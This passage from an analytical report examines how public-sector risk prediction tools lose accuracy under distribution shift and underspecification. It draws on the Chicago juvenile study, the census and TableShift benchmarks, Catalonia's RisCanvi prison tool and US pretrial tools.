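Many agencies have a fixed number of places on a programme, so they care more about the ranking than the percentage. Montana and colleagues therefore ranked the younger group with two models, one trained on the older group and one trained on the younger group, and checked whether the same people came out in the riskiest quarter. They did this with four fitting methods and two sets of features. They also ranked the older group with the different methods and feature sets to see how much those choices alone mattered.

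| What differed between the models | People ranked | Overlap in the top quarter | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generation in the training data | Younger group | 44% to 64% | 0.46 to 0.76 |
| The fitting method or the features | Older group | 65% to 98% | 0.77 to 0.99 |

The average overlap across generations was 53%. If a programme had 25 places for 100 teenagers, about 13 teenagers would get a place under both models, and the other 12 places would go to different people depending on the model. Two lists drawn at random would overlap by 25% on average.

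This comparison appears to show that distribution shift matters more than arbitrary modelling choices. Montana and colleagues conclude that the change of generation explains the lower overlap, rather than a general sensitivity of rankings to the choice of model. That is probably partly true, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generation well enough to show how much of the lower overlap it explains.

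A model trained on the younger group learned from a different generation than the older model did, and also from a different and fairly small sample of people. Two models trained on separate samples of the same generation would disagree too. Cooper and colleagues found a lot of this disagreement when they redrew the COMPAS training data. The Chicago figures suggest that it occurred there as well. With 35 features, the overlap was 44% for ordinary logistic regression and 64% for the lasso, although the people, features and generations were the same. If social change were the only cause of disagreement, it is hard to see why the lasso, which is designed to ignore noise, should raise the overlap by 20 points.

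A better control would train two models on separate random samples of the older group, each the size of the younger group, and use both to rank the younger group. Social change would explain most of the 53% if the two rankings overlapped by 90%, but very little if they overlapped by 60%.

The 65% to 98% range shows how much eight conventional choices mattered for the older group. It doesn't measure underspecification, because all the models learned from the same people and so share whatever was peculiar to that sample. Marx and colleagues searched for the competing models that fit equally well but disagree most. Nobody did that here, or retrained one method with many seeds, so the disagreement among all equally accurate models could be considerably larger.

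None of these overlaps is based on who was later arrested, so they also can't show which list of 25 teenagers was better. An agency would need to know how many teenagers on each list were later arrested.

Montana and colleagues don't conclude that courts should stop using risk tools, since judges and police officers may be just as slow to notice that a new generation is different. Their data can't show whether people adjust faster than a formula. Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2023), who have studied judges' bail decisions alongside algorithmic predictions, published a comment on the study in the same journal.

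### Fifty states and five years

The Chicago study is small because following children into adulthood is expensive. Census surveys allow tests on millions of people, though on easier questions. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduces five prediction tasks built from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. Each task has 255 datasets, one for each state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018.

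| Prediction | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner outcome | Accuracy of boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| Income above $50,000 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health insurance (low incomes, under 65) | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Commute longer than 20 minutes | 56.3% | 65.0% |
| Same address as a year ago (ages 18 to 35) | 73.6% | 75.7% |

These figures are for the whole country in 2018. Boosted trees are models that add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They are among the best methods for records arranged in rows and columns. The model in the last row beats a constant guess by only 2 points, so it has learned almost nothing that could go out of date.

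Ding and colleagues trained an income model on data from one state, tested it in the other 49, and described the results as unpredictable. Accuracy could rise or fall. So could the gap between racial groups in the share of people predicted to have a high income, which they used to measure fairness. Even after they adjusted a model to remove this gap in the state where it was trained, the gap could reappear in another state. A state that buys a model because an auditor found it fair in a neighbouring state therefore has limited evidence that it will be fair to its own residents.

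Changing the year did less damage than changing the place. A national income model trained on 2014 data was slightly less accurate by 2018, and its fairness gap hardly changed. The reason isn't obvious, and Ding and colleagues leave the question open. The four years included no recession and were much shorter than the gap between the Chicago generations. The experiment also can't test the delay public agencies face between recording a person's features and learning the outcome, because the survey records features and income at the same time.

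Part of the loss over time may come from the label. Wages rose between 2014 and 2018 while the threshold stayed at $50,000, so more people with the same job and education crossed it. An income of $50,000 was higher than what about 76% of people earned in 1994, but only 63% in the 2018 data. An agency that defines its label by a fixed sum of money will gradually end up predicting something different as wages rise.

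Comparing accuracy between years is also misleading. Boosted trees trained and tested on 1994 records classified 86.4% of people correctly, against 80.8% for trees trained and tested on 2018 records. Shift can't explain this difference, because each model was tested on data from the year it was trained on. The 1994 task was easier, because guessing that nobody earned more than $50,000 would have been right for about three-quarters of people.

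The results by state suggest that an income model moved from one state to another faces concept shift, meaning that people with the same features have different chances of a high income in the two states. A single national model classified 81.7% of people correctly, and separate models for each state classified 82.8% correctly. If the same features implied the same chance of a high income everywhere, splitting the data should bring no such gain. Concept shift is plausible here because the same job pays more in some states than in others. The evidence isn't conclusive, because fifty small models can also together capture more detail than one large model can.

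### Fifteen tasks that all showed a loss

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) covers a wider collection of 15 tasks, drawn from surveys, hospital records, schools and lenders. In each task, the training and test populations differ in a recorded way, such as region or type of insurance. The table lists the ten tasks closest to public services. The loss is the accuracy of well-tuned boosted trees on new cases from the training population minus their accuracy on cases from the test population.

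| Prediction | What differs between training and test cases | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| Public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Low degree completion at a college | Type of institution | 11.2 |
| Death in intensive care | Type of insurance | 6.3 |
| Diabetic patient's return to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 |
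| High level of lead in a child's blood | Poverty level | 5.1 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 |
| Receiving food stamps | Region | 2.4 |
| Unemployment | Education level | 1.3 |
| Income above $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

The median loss over all 15 tasks is 5.1 points, but it would be wrong to expect a typical model to lose that much. Gardner and colleagues included a task only if strong ordinary models did significantly differently on the two populations. That is a reasonable way to build a test for new methods, since a method can't close a gap that doesn't exist. It also means that the collection can't show how common such gaps are. (The voting task may be a marginal case, with a loss only about 1.6 times its standard error.)

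The three tasks split by region lost between 1.3 and 2.6 points, less than most of the others. These tasks are the closest to what happens when an agency moves a model from one part of the country to another. Many of the larger losses come from a harsher test, in which the model makes predictions for a kind of person or institution absent from its training data. Agencies sometimes use models this way, for instance when a programme opens to a new group of claimants, and the 14.5-point loss on public health insurance is a warning about that situation in particular.

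### How far the base rate explains the losses

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 kinds of model on these tasks. Models that did well on familiar cases also tended to do well on unfamiliar ones, with a correlation of 0.81. Accuracy on familiar cases and the change in the base rate together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on unfamiliar cases.

The correlation of 0.81 seems to contradict D'Amour and colleagues because it pools good and bad models across 15 tasks, and an easy task tends to remain fairly easy after a shift. D'Amour and colleagues compared genetic scores that were nearly tied in one population, and found that knowing which did best there was of little use in picking the best in another. An agency can still use a held-out test to reject a poor model, but can't rely on it to choose among several good ones that differ by a fraction of a point.

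The base rate affects accuracy partly through arithmetic. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of people without the outcome and misses 40% of people with it. If 10% of people have the outcome, the model's accuracy is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%. If 40% have it, accuracy falls to 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%, even though neither error rate has changed.

The base rate can change when the mix of people changes, or when people with the same features have a new risk. In Chicago, for example, fewer people had an arrest, but the weights had changed as well. The 99% figure therefore doesn't show that most of the damage comes from base-rate shift in the strict sense, where the features typical of each outcome stay the same. Gardner and colleagues say that nearly all real shifts are an unknown mixture of the three types, and they treat their own attempt to separate them as exploratory.

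Another collection, WhyShift, from the paper *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, focuses more on the type of shift. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses six of its settings, which cover both covariate and concept shift. The distinction matters because reweighting old cases helps only with covariate shift.

### Whether robust training helps

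Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training cases. Researchers have proposed alternatives meant to make models less sensitive to a change of population, and Gardner and colleagues tested many of them on the same tasks.

Some methods train for the worst case. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the error for whichever group has the highest error. The employment office described earlier had a model that was wrong about 10% of people with a recent job and 30% of people without one. Group DRO would prefer a model that was wrong about 16% and 20%, because its highest group error is lower.

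| | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Error, people with a recent job | 10% | 16% |
| Error, people without a recent job | 30% | 20% |
| Overall error in the old records (80% had a recent job) | 14% | 16.8% |
| Overall error after the office takes over a poorer district (40% had one) | 22% | 18.4% |

Ordinary training selects the first model, and group DRO selects the second, which works better in the poorer district. If the district had been richer, choosing the second model would have had no benefit. If the largest local employer automated its warehouse, neither model would account for the change, because group DRO protects against changes in the mix of groups in its records but not against new outcomes within those groups.

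Domain generalisation instead looks for patterns that hold in every place or group in the training data, in the hope that they will also hold in a new one. It needs data from at least two places or groups, and ten of the 15 tasks have suitable data. The method could help the imaginary court if its records came from several counties with different warrant policies, because a pattern that depended on one policy would fail in some of the counties. It would not help if every county had the same policy.

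In the experiments, no method consistently did better than the ordinary models. Methods that guard against a changed mix of groups could reduce the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases, but they did so by lowering accuracy on familiar cases. Narrowing the gap this way has little value. A model that is wrong about 24% of people in every group has no gap, yet it would do worse than the ordinary model in both columns of the employment office's history. An agency should ask a vendor for the model's accuracy in the new population and treat the size of the gap as secondary.

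The comparison is somewhat unfair to the robust methods. Gardner and colleagues trained the DRO versions with a simple neural network, and boosted trees are often at least as good as neural networks on this kind of data. A robust neural network may therefore lose to boosted trees because of the network rather than the robust training. An agency choosing a model only needs to know which is more accurate, but a researcher evaluating robust training should compare the robust network with the same network trained in the ordinary way.

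The result also doesn't rule out every repair, because the experiments assume that the analyst knows nothing about the new population, not even its features. Gardner and colleagues report that methods designed for a changed base rate didn't remove the losses, but they tested methods that have to prepare for an unknown change in advance. The finding doesn't cover importance weighting, which uses the new population's features, or the base-rate correction, which uses an estimate of the new base rate. An employment office that has just taken over a poorer district already has its new clients' files, so it could use importance weighting.

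Ding and colleagues tested methods that adjust a model to treat groups more equally, and the effects also varied by state. One simple adjustment lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by nearly 5 in others. The study didn't test robust training.

### Newer models and missing columns

Work since 2025 has extended these tests to newer kinds of model. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* tests a pretrained neural network on three of the TableShift tasks and on WhyShift. The network takes an agency's old cases and new cases together as input, then makes its predictions. *Beyond IID* (2026) also studies how general such models are. These models may well be more accurate on average, but they can't distinguish the two warehouse worlds, because the files are identical in both.

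Time can also change which type of model is best. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports that on data that change over time, methods that look up similar past cases did significantly worse and fell behind tree-based models. This makes sense because the most similar case may predate the change. The same paper points out that shift also occurs within the training data. A court that trains a model on ten years of records averages over ten years of policy, and a random split into training and test data hides this.

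Columns often disappear from government data, a problem the census tasks don't include. Suppose the county changes its software and no longer records old missed hearings. The court's tool still requires a value there, so somebody has to fill the gap. *TabFSBench* (2025) tests such changes on 12 datasets by removing or altering features, and measures the loss as a percentage of the original performance. If the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.72 after two columns disappear, the loss is 10%. The datasets come from existing collections and the researchers decide which features to remove, so how well the results apply to government depends on how closely those choices match what happens when an agency replaces a form.

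### From researchers' models to agencies' tools

In all these studies, a loss of accuracy can arise because the model suits the new population poorly or because that population is harder to predict. Suppose a benefits office's model is correct for 80% of people at home and 72% in a new region. If a model trained in the new region would be correct for 80%, the whole loss comes from using the old model, and retraining would recover it. But if the local model would manage only 73%, the new region is harder to predict even for a model trained there, and retraining would gain only one point. The losses in the TableShift table don't separate these two cases. Separating them requires comparing the imported model with a local one on the same people. The imported model can be less accurate than the local one even when it is more accurate in the new region than it was at home.

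The researchers also built all of these models themselves. A tool in use may do better, because it has richer records about a narrower group of people or because staff notice odd scores and override them. It may also do worse, because an agency's records change with its forms, its software and the habits of whoever fills them in, while the Census Bureau defines its questions carefully and keeps them fairly constant. Nobody can tell from the benchmarks which effect is larger.

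No one acted on the predictions, so a high score couldn't have changed the outcome by leading to supervision or extra patrols. This makes the Chicago result easier to interpret. A court that acted on the scores could not tell from its own records alone whether a low arrest rate among high-scoring teenagers meant that the model was wrong or that the help they received had worked.

Bao, Zhou and colleagues warn in *It's COMPASlicated* that researchers often use criminal justice risk-assessment datasets to demonstrate a method's performance without accounting for the complexity of the justice system behind the data. An arrest depends on the police officer's behaviour as well as that of the person arrested. If a method trained in one city predicts arrests well in another, it may have coped with a change in behaviour, or the two police forces may just make arrests in similar ways.

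An agency can run the same kind of test on records it already holds. It trains a model on cases up to some past year and tests it on later years, or trains on some of its districts and tests on the others. For a court, this takes an analyst a few days, and it tests the court's own model instead of a researcher's. But the result covers only changes that appear in the records. A court whose records end before it began sending text messages would pass the test without learning how its model performs after that change.

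## A prison risk tool in Catalonia re-examined from its own records

Catalonia's prison service already has the records needed for such a test. It has used a risk tool called RisCanvi since 2009, and Singh and Castillo used the service's files to train new models on people released up to 2018 and test them on people released in 2019. They measured how often equally accurate models disagree, and their tables also show that the change in population did more damage than this disagreement.

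### What staff record and who uses it

Staff are supposed to assess every prisoner every six months, though for most prisoners the gaps are longer. A short version of RisCanvi has 10 items and rates a person's risk as high or low. The full version has 43 items and rates risk as high, medium or low. Twenty of the 43 items are static, such as the age at which someone started offending. The other 23 are dynamic, such as education and drug abuse, and should lower the risk if the prisoner makes progress.

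The tool predicts five things: self-harm, violence in prison, breaches of the sentence, violent reoffending and general reoffending. Experts chose the points for three of them by hand in 2010, according to *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an external audit by Dribia Data Research for the Catalan government. In the short version's score for violence in prison, for example, a history of violence adds 3 points, a lack of money adds 2, and serving a sentence rather than awaiting trial subtracts 3. A sentenced prisoner with a history of violence and no money gets 2 points, below the high-risk cut-off of 5. The weights for general reoffending and breaches come from logistic regression, and nobody updated them or their cut-offs between May 2017 and the audit.

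The risk level informs the staff's evaluation, which judges consider when they decide on parole or a change in prison conditions. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, an official says the result guides decisions without determining them, but also that it matches the validators' decision in at least 95% of cases. Either the tool is usually right by the validators' standards or they rarely question it. Singh and Castillo cite reports of cases in which staff gave reasons for lowering a high score, and prosecutors then used the original score to oppose release.

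### A label that takes five years

The label in Singh and Castillo's study is whether a person returns to prison within five years of release because of a new crime. Officials checked by hand, and not regularly, that the crime was new, because courts can be slow and people sometimes return to prison for crimes they committed before their first sentence. Singh and Castillo's dataset is 17 times larger than the one behind the current tool, so the current tool's dataset must have about 1,000 cases.

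The auditors also lacked a recorded outcome for each assessment, without which the prison service can't retrain the model or check its accuracy. The auditors found no documentation of how the 2017 model was trained, so they couldn't reproduce it.

Singh and Castillo wrote a program that applies the legal rules to a person's court cases. It ignores cases connected with the sentence just served and looks for a conviction for a crime committed after release, or a new pretrial detention, within five years. Researchers at the Justice Department checked random samples and explained the mistakes, and Singh and Castillo revised the program until its labels matched the researchers' labels. It then reproduced the correct labels for all releases from 2010 to 2015. The final dataset has 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019. *Algorithmic determination of recidivism outcomes for improved risk prediction*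 (Singh, 2025), from an earlier stage of the project, also covered violent reoffending.

A program removes the delay caused by paperwork, but it still takes five years to know that a person has stayed out of prison. Suppose two men leave prison in June 2018. One is back by December and can be labelled then. The other never returns and can't be labelled until June 2023. A training set compiled in 2019 can include the first man but not the second, so its most recent cases are all people who returned to prison.

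| Year of release | Use in the study | Releases | Share who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | Training | 8,177 | 44% |
| 2015–2018 | Training | 1,958 | 100% |
| 2019 | Test | 1,881 | 29% |

The totals imply that the training set leaves out about 5,500 people released between 2015 and 2018, and that roughly 700 of them reoffended too late to count. The true reoffending rate for those years was therefore about 36%. Adding the 1,958 known reoffenders raises the rate in the training set as a whole to 55%, almost twice the rate in 2019.

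### How well the current tool predicts

Among the 2019 releases, RisCanvi rated only about 86 of the 545 people who reoffended as high risk, a false negative rate of 84.3%. It also rated about 69 of the 1,336 who didn't reoffend as high risk, a false positive rate of 5.2%. Its accuracy was 71.5%, but a rule that rated nobody as high risk would have been about 71% accurate. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of reoffenders a tool flags and the share of other people it doesn't flag, is more informative here. RisCanvi scored 55.3% on this measure, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

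Much of this is due to the cut-offs, which Dribia Data Research explain keep false positives low but produce many false negatives. For people released in 2015, the full version's false negative rate for general reoffending was 81.3% if only a high rating counted as a prediction of reoffending. (Their label also counted new community sentences, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.) The short version's rate was only 40%, but it wrongly flagged 31% of people who didn't reoffend. A better cut-off would help only to a limited extent, because neither version separates reoffenders from other people well. The AUC was 0.65 for the full version and 0.68 for the short one.

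The auditors also compared the full version's AUC for violent reoffending with earlier results. It was 0.80 in the original 2010 study, 0.69 in a 2017 review and 0.68 in the audit. The auditors suggest that patterns of reoffending may have changed. But they also suspect that the 2010 study tested the tool on the data its designers had used to build it, in which case the AUC would probably have fallen even if nothing had changed.

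Accounts of the tool's reliability differ considerably. The Justice Department told the Catalan newspaper Ara that the auditors had found "a robust predictive capacity", put the tool's success rate at 75% to 80%, and said it was working on a new calibration. A second audit, Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, reverse-engineered the tool from outside. Desmarais (2024) reports that this audit found "substantial deficiencies" in reliability. The department is right that the tool's AUC is similar to those of tools abroad. But if the success rate means accuracy, it is much less reassuring, because a rule that flags nobody comes close to 75% to 80% for general reoffending. Dribia Data Research, the auditors the department cited, recommended replacing the model or at least reconsidering the cut-offs.

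### Seventy-eight scoring systems

Singh and Castillo trained scoring systems whose scores a person could add up by hand. Each item gets a whole number of points, either from 0 to 9 or one of three larger values. Higher values on an item always mean higher risk, so a prisoner who makes progress on a dynamic item can't get a worse score for it. Training minimises the average of the false positive and false negative rates, which stops the more common outcome from dominating.

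The researchers ran the training with ten random seeds. Starting from each result, they searched for other systems whose training error was at most 1 percentage point higher and whose error rates differed as little as possible between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They found 78 systems, any of which the prison service could reasonably have chosen.

For people released from prison in 2019, two systems picked at random gave the same prediction 91% of the time, far more often than the theoretical minimum. All 78 systems agreed about nearly 70% of people. For the other 30%, or about 560 people, the average agreement between two systems works out at 70%, the same as if the systems had split 64 to 14 on each person. Most of these people had scores close to the threshold. The points for many items varied widely between systems, so the systems weren't near-copies of one another.

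Singh and Castillo attribute the high agreement to the systems mostly making the same mistakes. They suggest that the extra requirements may have helped, since a system had to reward progress and treat groups similarly as well as be accurate. In the COMPAS experiments, a model usually had to meet only an accuracy standard.

This explanation is plausible, but the contrast with COMPAS is smaller than it looks. Marx and colleagues found that the choice of model affected 44% of people in the COMPAS data. The closest figure here is not the 9% average disagreement but the 30% of people on whom at least one of the 78 systems disagreed with the others. Marx and colleagues also searched for a model that disagreed about each person, whereas Singh and Castillo searched for fair models and counted the disagreements among those they found. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that a targeted search remains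 to be done, which could raise the 30% but not lower it. Cooper and colleagues, who found much lower agreement, trained each model on a different sample of the training cases, while all 78 systems here were trained on the same people.

### More false alarms in 2019

All the new models wrongly flagged many more people in 2019 than in the training data, and also missed fewer reoffenders.

| | False positive rate, training | False positive rate, 2019 | False negative rate, training | False negative rate, 2019 |
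|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring system (average of ten seeds) | 26.1% | 43.0% | 22.4% | 17.0% |
| Boosted trees | 26.2% | 46.6% | 17.7% | 12.1% |
| RisCanvi (2010–2014 only for training) | 2.9% | 5.2% | 84.7% | 84.3% |

The scoring system's accuracy fell from 76% to 64.6%. Reoffending also fell, from 55% of the training set to 29% of the 2019 releases, but this explains little of the drop in accuracy. A change in the base rate alone would have left both error rates unchanged, because each rate covers only people with the same outcome, and accuracy would have fallen only to 75%.

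Overfitting, where a model learns the noise in its training cases, can't explain the pattern on its own either, because it would normally raise both error rates. Here one rate rose and the other fell, as if everyone's score had gone up. The scoring system flagged about 54% of the training set and 55% of the 2019 releases, although the share who reoffended had almost halved. Similarly, the imaginary court's tool flagged as many people after the text messages as before.

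The choice among similar systems mattered much less. The false positive rate in 2019 had a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points across the ten seeds, while the rise they shared was 17 points. A prison service that checked only whether its candidate models agreed would have found 91% agreement and missed the rise.

### Whether the missing successes skewed the models

The gap in the training set could have caused such a rise. In that set, nobody who stayed out of prison was released after 2014, while 35% of the reoffenders were. Any item that staff recorded more often after 2014 would therefore look like a sign of reoffending.

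Suppose that staff ticked "lack of financial resources" for 40% of prisoners up to 2014 and 60% afterwards, perhaps because of new guidance, and that the item is unrelated to reoffending. In the training set, 40% of the people who stayed out have the item, compared with 0.65 × 40% + 0.35 × 60% = 47% of reoffenders. Training could therefore give the item points. Of the prisoners released in 2019, 60% have the item and would get higher scores whether or not they went on to reoffend. False positives would rise and false negatives would fall, as they did.

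This is an inference from the published tables, and the evidence for it is mixed. Singh and Castillo don't discuss the rise in false positives among their limitations or test for its cause in the appendices. They do report that training on 2010–2014 alone gave consistently lower accuracy. So including the recent reoffenders seems to have helped overall, though it could also have pushed scores up. The false positive rate of the models trained without them would largely settle the question, but Singh and Castillo omitted those results.

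RisCanvi is a useful comparison because it didn't learn from this training set. Its false positive rate also rose, from 2.9% to 5.2%, too much to be due to chance. The odds of a false positive rose by about 84%, and the same increase would take the scoring system's false positive rate from 26% to 39%. The comparison is rough, because RisCanvi flags only people with extreme scores. But it suggests that much of the rise in the new models' false positives would have happened without the skewed training set, because people who stayed out of prison in 2019 had riskier-looking records than their predecessors. RisCanvi's false negative rate barely changed, so the skew is a more plausible explanation for the fall in the new models' false negatives.

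Singh and Castillo note that RisCanvi's accuracy on the training data drops to 49.7% if the 2015–2018 reoffenders are included. This implies that it flagged only about 3% of them, compared with 15% of the earlier reoffenders and 16% of those released in 2019. These added reoffenders evidently differed from the others in some way, but the reason is unclear. A gradual change in records would not have disappeared in 2019, so the cause may be a peculiarity of the 2015–2018 data.

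Part of the shift may come from changes in who gets a full assessment. Dribia Data Research found that full assessments became more common, especially for people convicted of sexual offences or offences against persons. Officials told the auditors that property offenders are the ones who tend to have established criminal careers. If the data increasingly included people with serious crimes on file but a lower chance of returning to prison, that would produce both the fall in reoffending and the rise in false positives, even if no individual's risk had changed.

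### Giving each prisoner the lowest score

Singh and Castillo propose dealing with the disagreement among the 78 systems by giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of them produces. A prisoner then counts as high risk only if all 78 give a high-risk score.

| On the 2019 releases | Single scoring system | Lowest-risk policy | RisCanvi | Flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% | 71.5% | 71% |
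| Balanced accuracy | 70.0% | 70.6% | 55.3% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 43.0% | 27.8% | 5.2% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 17.0% | 31.1% | 84.3% | 100% |

Compared with a single scoring system, the policy wrongly rates about 200 fewer people as high risk but misses about 77 more reoffenders. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this harm to public safety and point out that the current tool misses far more reoffenders. The policy also reduces the largest gap in false positive rates between groups from 2.5 percentage points to 0.5.

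Their legal argument starts from *favor rei*, the principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Spain's 1979 prison law requires a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behaviour as release approaches, so they argue that doubt is part of the assessment and the principle should extend to it. Prisoners also can't see how the tool scores them, which makes it hard for them to show that an equally good model would have given a better result. Under the policy, a prisoner automatically gets the better result if any of the 78 models gives it, as if they had won an appeal. Each score still comes from one system that staff can read, unlike an average over many.

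One problem with the policy is that its leniency depends on the number of systems. Adding a system can lower a prisoner's score but never raise it, so a longer search would tend to flag fewer people. The 78 systems came from ten seeds and a limit on computing time, and neither reflects a view about how many missed reoffenders are acceptable. The policy also assumes that a high score harms the prisoner. But staff also use RisCanvi to plan rehabilitation, where a prisoner with a low score could lose a place on a programme. Singh and Castillo respond that a different kind of model, designed to predict which help works, should guide rehabilitation.

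The gain in accuracy is also weaker evidence for the policy than it seems, because when 71% of people don't reoffend, flagging fewer people tends to raise accuracy. Balanced accuracy doesn't have this problem, and the policy raised it by only 0.6 points in 2019. On the training data, the policy lowered it by 2.2 points, from 75.8% to 73.6%. A policy that lowers balanced accuracy on the old cases and raises it slightly on the new ones is probably compensating for scores that had become too high. Singh and Castillo say the policy works because of the missing successes and because most people don't reoffend. They regard the missing successes as a normal part of predicting reoffending, since any up-to-date training set will have this gap.

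They compared the policy with averaging the systems' scores, picking one system at random and taking the highest score, but not with raising the threshold of a single system. If raising the threshold removed as many false positives for each added false negative as the policy did, the policy's benefit would come mostly from flagging fewer people rather than from resolving disagreement between the systems.

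The correction could also become wrong as court practice changes. Albalat (2026) reports in *A Catalunya creix el nombre de presos, que s'acosta als 10.000* that the number of prisoners in Catalonia fell from 10,532 at the end of 2010 to 7,713 at the end of 2022, then rose to 9,597 by August 2026. Justice Department sources attribute the rise to more policing and to changes in the courts. Repeat offenders with more than three sentences for similar crimes used to pay a fine but now go to prison. Under the label, a man who kept stealing after his release could once have counted as a success because he never went back to prison. If he now counts as a reoffender, a model trained on the old outcomes will underestimate his risk, and taking the lowest of 78 such scores will increase the error.

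## What is known about tools already in use

Catalonia is unusual because outsiders could compare its tool's scores with what later happened to the people scored. Few agencies publish such a comparison, so nobody knows how often distribution shift or underspecification makes public tools fail. The evidence comes from follow-ups of a few tools in courts, hospitals and schools, and from surveys of systems that were cancelled or led to lawsuits.

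### What would demonstrate a failure

To show that a change in population has made a tool perform worse, an evaluator needs the tool's scores for recent cases and the outcomes that followed. The evaluator then compares the tool's performance on those cases with the original validation, using the same measure and the same label. A drop shows that the tool performs worse than its developers reported, but shift may not be the cause. The original figure may have been too high, as the auditors suspected of RisCanvi's 2010 study. The agency may also have acted on the scores and prevented some of the predicted outcomes, or it may now observe outcomes for a different set of people.

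Underspecification is harder to demonstrate than shift, because the evaluator needs the original training data to retrain the model several times and compare the copies on current cases. None of the follow-ups below includes such a test, so they provide evidence about shift but almost none about underspecification.

### Old bail data and new bail rules

The term "zombie predictions" comes from *Danger Ahead*, a law article that Koepke and Robinson drafted in 2018. They argue that American pretrial tools were trained on data from courts that offered defendants little help, so the tools will overestimate risk in courts that have since reformed. The concern is reasonable given the dates of the training data.

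| Tool | Period of the original data | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's pretrial tool | July 1998 to June 1999 (revised with 2005 data) | Over 2,300 |
| COMPAS | January 2004 to November 2005 | 30,000 |
| Ohio's pretrial tool | September 2006 to October 2007 | Over 1,800 |
| Florida's pretrial tool | January to March 2011 | 1,757 |

Two kinds of reform matter most to the argument. Reminders and supervision make missed hearings less likely, and ending money bail should reduce rearrests, because research suggests that even a short stay in jail makes people more likely to offend after release. Koepke and Robinson cite a study of Harris County, Texas, which estimated what would have happened between 2008 and 2013 if the county had released the defendants who received the lowest bail, $500. It would have released 40,000 more people before trial, and they would have committed about 1,600 fewer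 felonies and 2,400 fewer misdemeanours. A tool trained on the old records would compare people who go home the same day with people who spent days or weeks in jail before release.

They also describe how the error could sustain itself. A judge who sees an inflated score may order strict conditions, such as a GPS monitor. Several studies have found that low-risk defendants do worse under such conditions than without them. The county's results then look disappointing, and officials may blame the reform.

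The argument is sound but incomplete, because reform can also lead to underestimates of risk. When judges release people they used to jail, the old data can understate risk because of selective labels. And if a court never introduced reminders, its tool can't be wrong from failing to account for them. In a survey that Koepke and Robinson cite, the share of pretrial programmes that phoned defendants before a hearing fell from over 40% in 1989 to 30% in 2009. Only outcomes from a particular court can show which effect is larger there.

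### What happened in Denver and Mesa County

The article's most detailed outcome data are for the Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool, which sorts defendants into four categories. Its designers published a revised version in October 2012, and Colorado's bail reform became law in May 2013. The table compares the designers' projections with actual outcomes in two places in 2014.

| Category | Missed hearings, projected | Denver | Mesa County | New offences, projected | Denver | Mesa County |
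|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 5% | 5% | 7% | 9% | 4% | 11% |
| 2 | 15% | 14% | 9% | 20% | 7% | 21% |
| 3 | 23% | 16% | 13% | 31% | 14% | 25% |
| 4 (highest risk) | 49% | 23% | 15% | 42% | 20% | 28% |

The projections for the top category were badly wrong. A judge would read that half of such defendants miss a hearing, when fewer than a quarter did. The categories were still in the right order, since each had a higher rate than the one below it in both places and on both outcomes.

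It is less clear that the reform caused the gap. In 2013, when the law was in force for only part of the year, 20% of people in Denver's top category missed a hearing. In 2014, its first full year, 23% did. If the reform were the main cause, the gap between projection and outcome should have widened in 2014, but it narrowed slightly. Denver may have introduced reminders or other services before the state acted.

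Another possible explanation is that staff in Denver may have scored some items more severely than staff elsewhere, which would move people of moderate risk into the top category and lower its rate of missed hearings. The designers expected 8% of defendants to fall in the top category, but Denver placed 22% there in 2012, before the law passed. Koepke and Robinson say the reason for the difference is unclear, and note that Denver supplied 13% of the cases used to build the tool.

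A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. If released defendants had the same mix of categories as everyone assessed, the tool's projections imply that 24% of Denver's defendants would miss a hearing in 2013, while the actual rates imply 14%. For the designers' own sample, the projections imply about 17.5%. About a third of the 10-point gap therefore corresponds to Denver's lower rate of missed hearings compared with that sample. The rest arises because Denver put more people in the higher categories without having more missed hearings.

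Denver's figures for new offences fit the zombie argument better. They were less than half the projection in all four categories, as one would expect if something had lowered everyone's risk. The same pattern would appear if Denver counted new offences more narrowly than the designers did. In Mesa County, new offences were slightly above the projection in the two lowest categories.

The Public Safety Assessment shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. The projection from its developers' data was that 40% of people in the highest category for missed hearings would miss one, but the rate in the validation data was 30%. In the lowest category, the projection was 10% and the actual rate was 12%. A general fall in risk would have lowered both rates. Overfitting is unlikely with so many training cases, but the score may be more weakly linked to missed hearings in the jurisdictions used for validation.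 For new arrests, the rate in the highest category was 52%, close to the projected 55%, and the rate in one middle category was 4 percentage points above its projection.

These figures show that pretrial tools can badly overstate the risk for people in their highest categories. The figures don't show that bail reform caused this, and Koepke and Robinson themselves describe the early evidence as sparse.

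The article also describes the Level of Service tools, which Canadian researchers built on the histories of Canadian offenders and American prisons then adopted widely. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found that the tools' predictions were significantly less accurate for American offenders. Independent assessors have tended to report worse results than the tools' creators, so part of the difference may come from who did the testing.

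### New York's long wait

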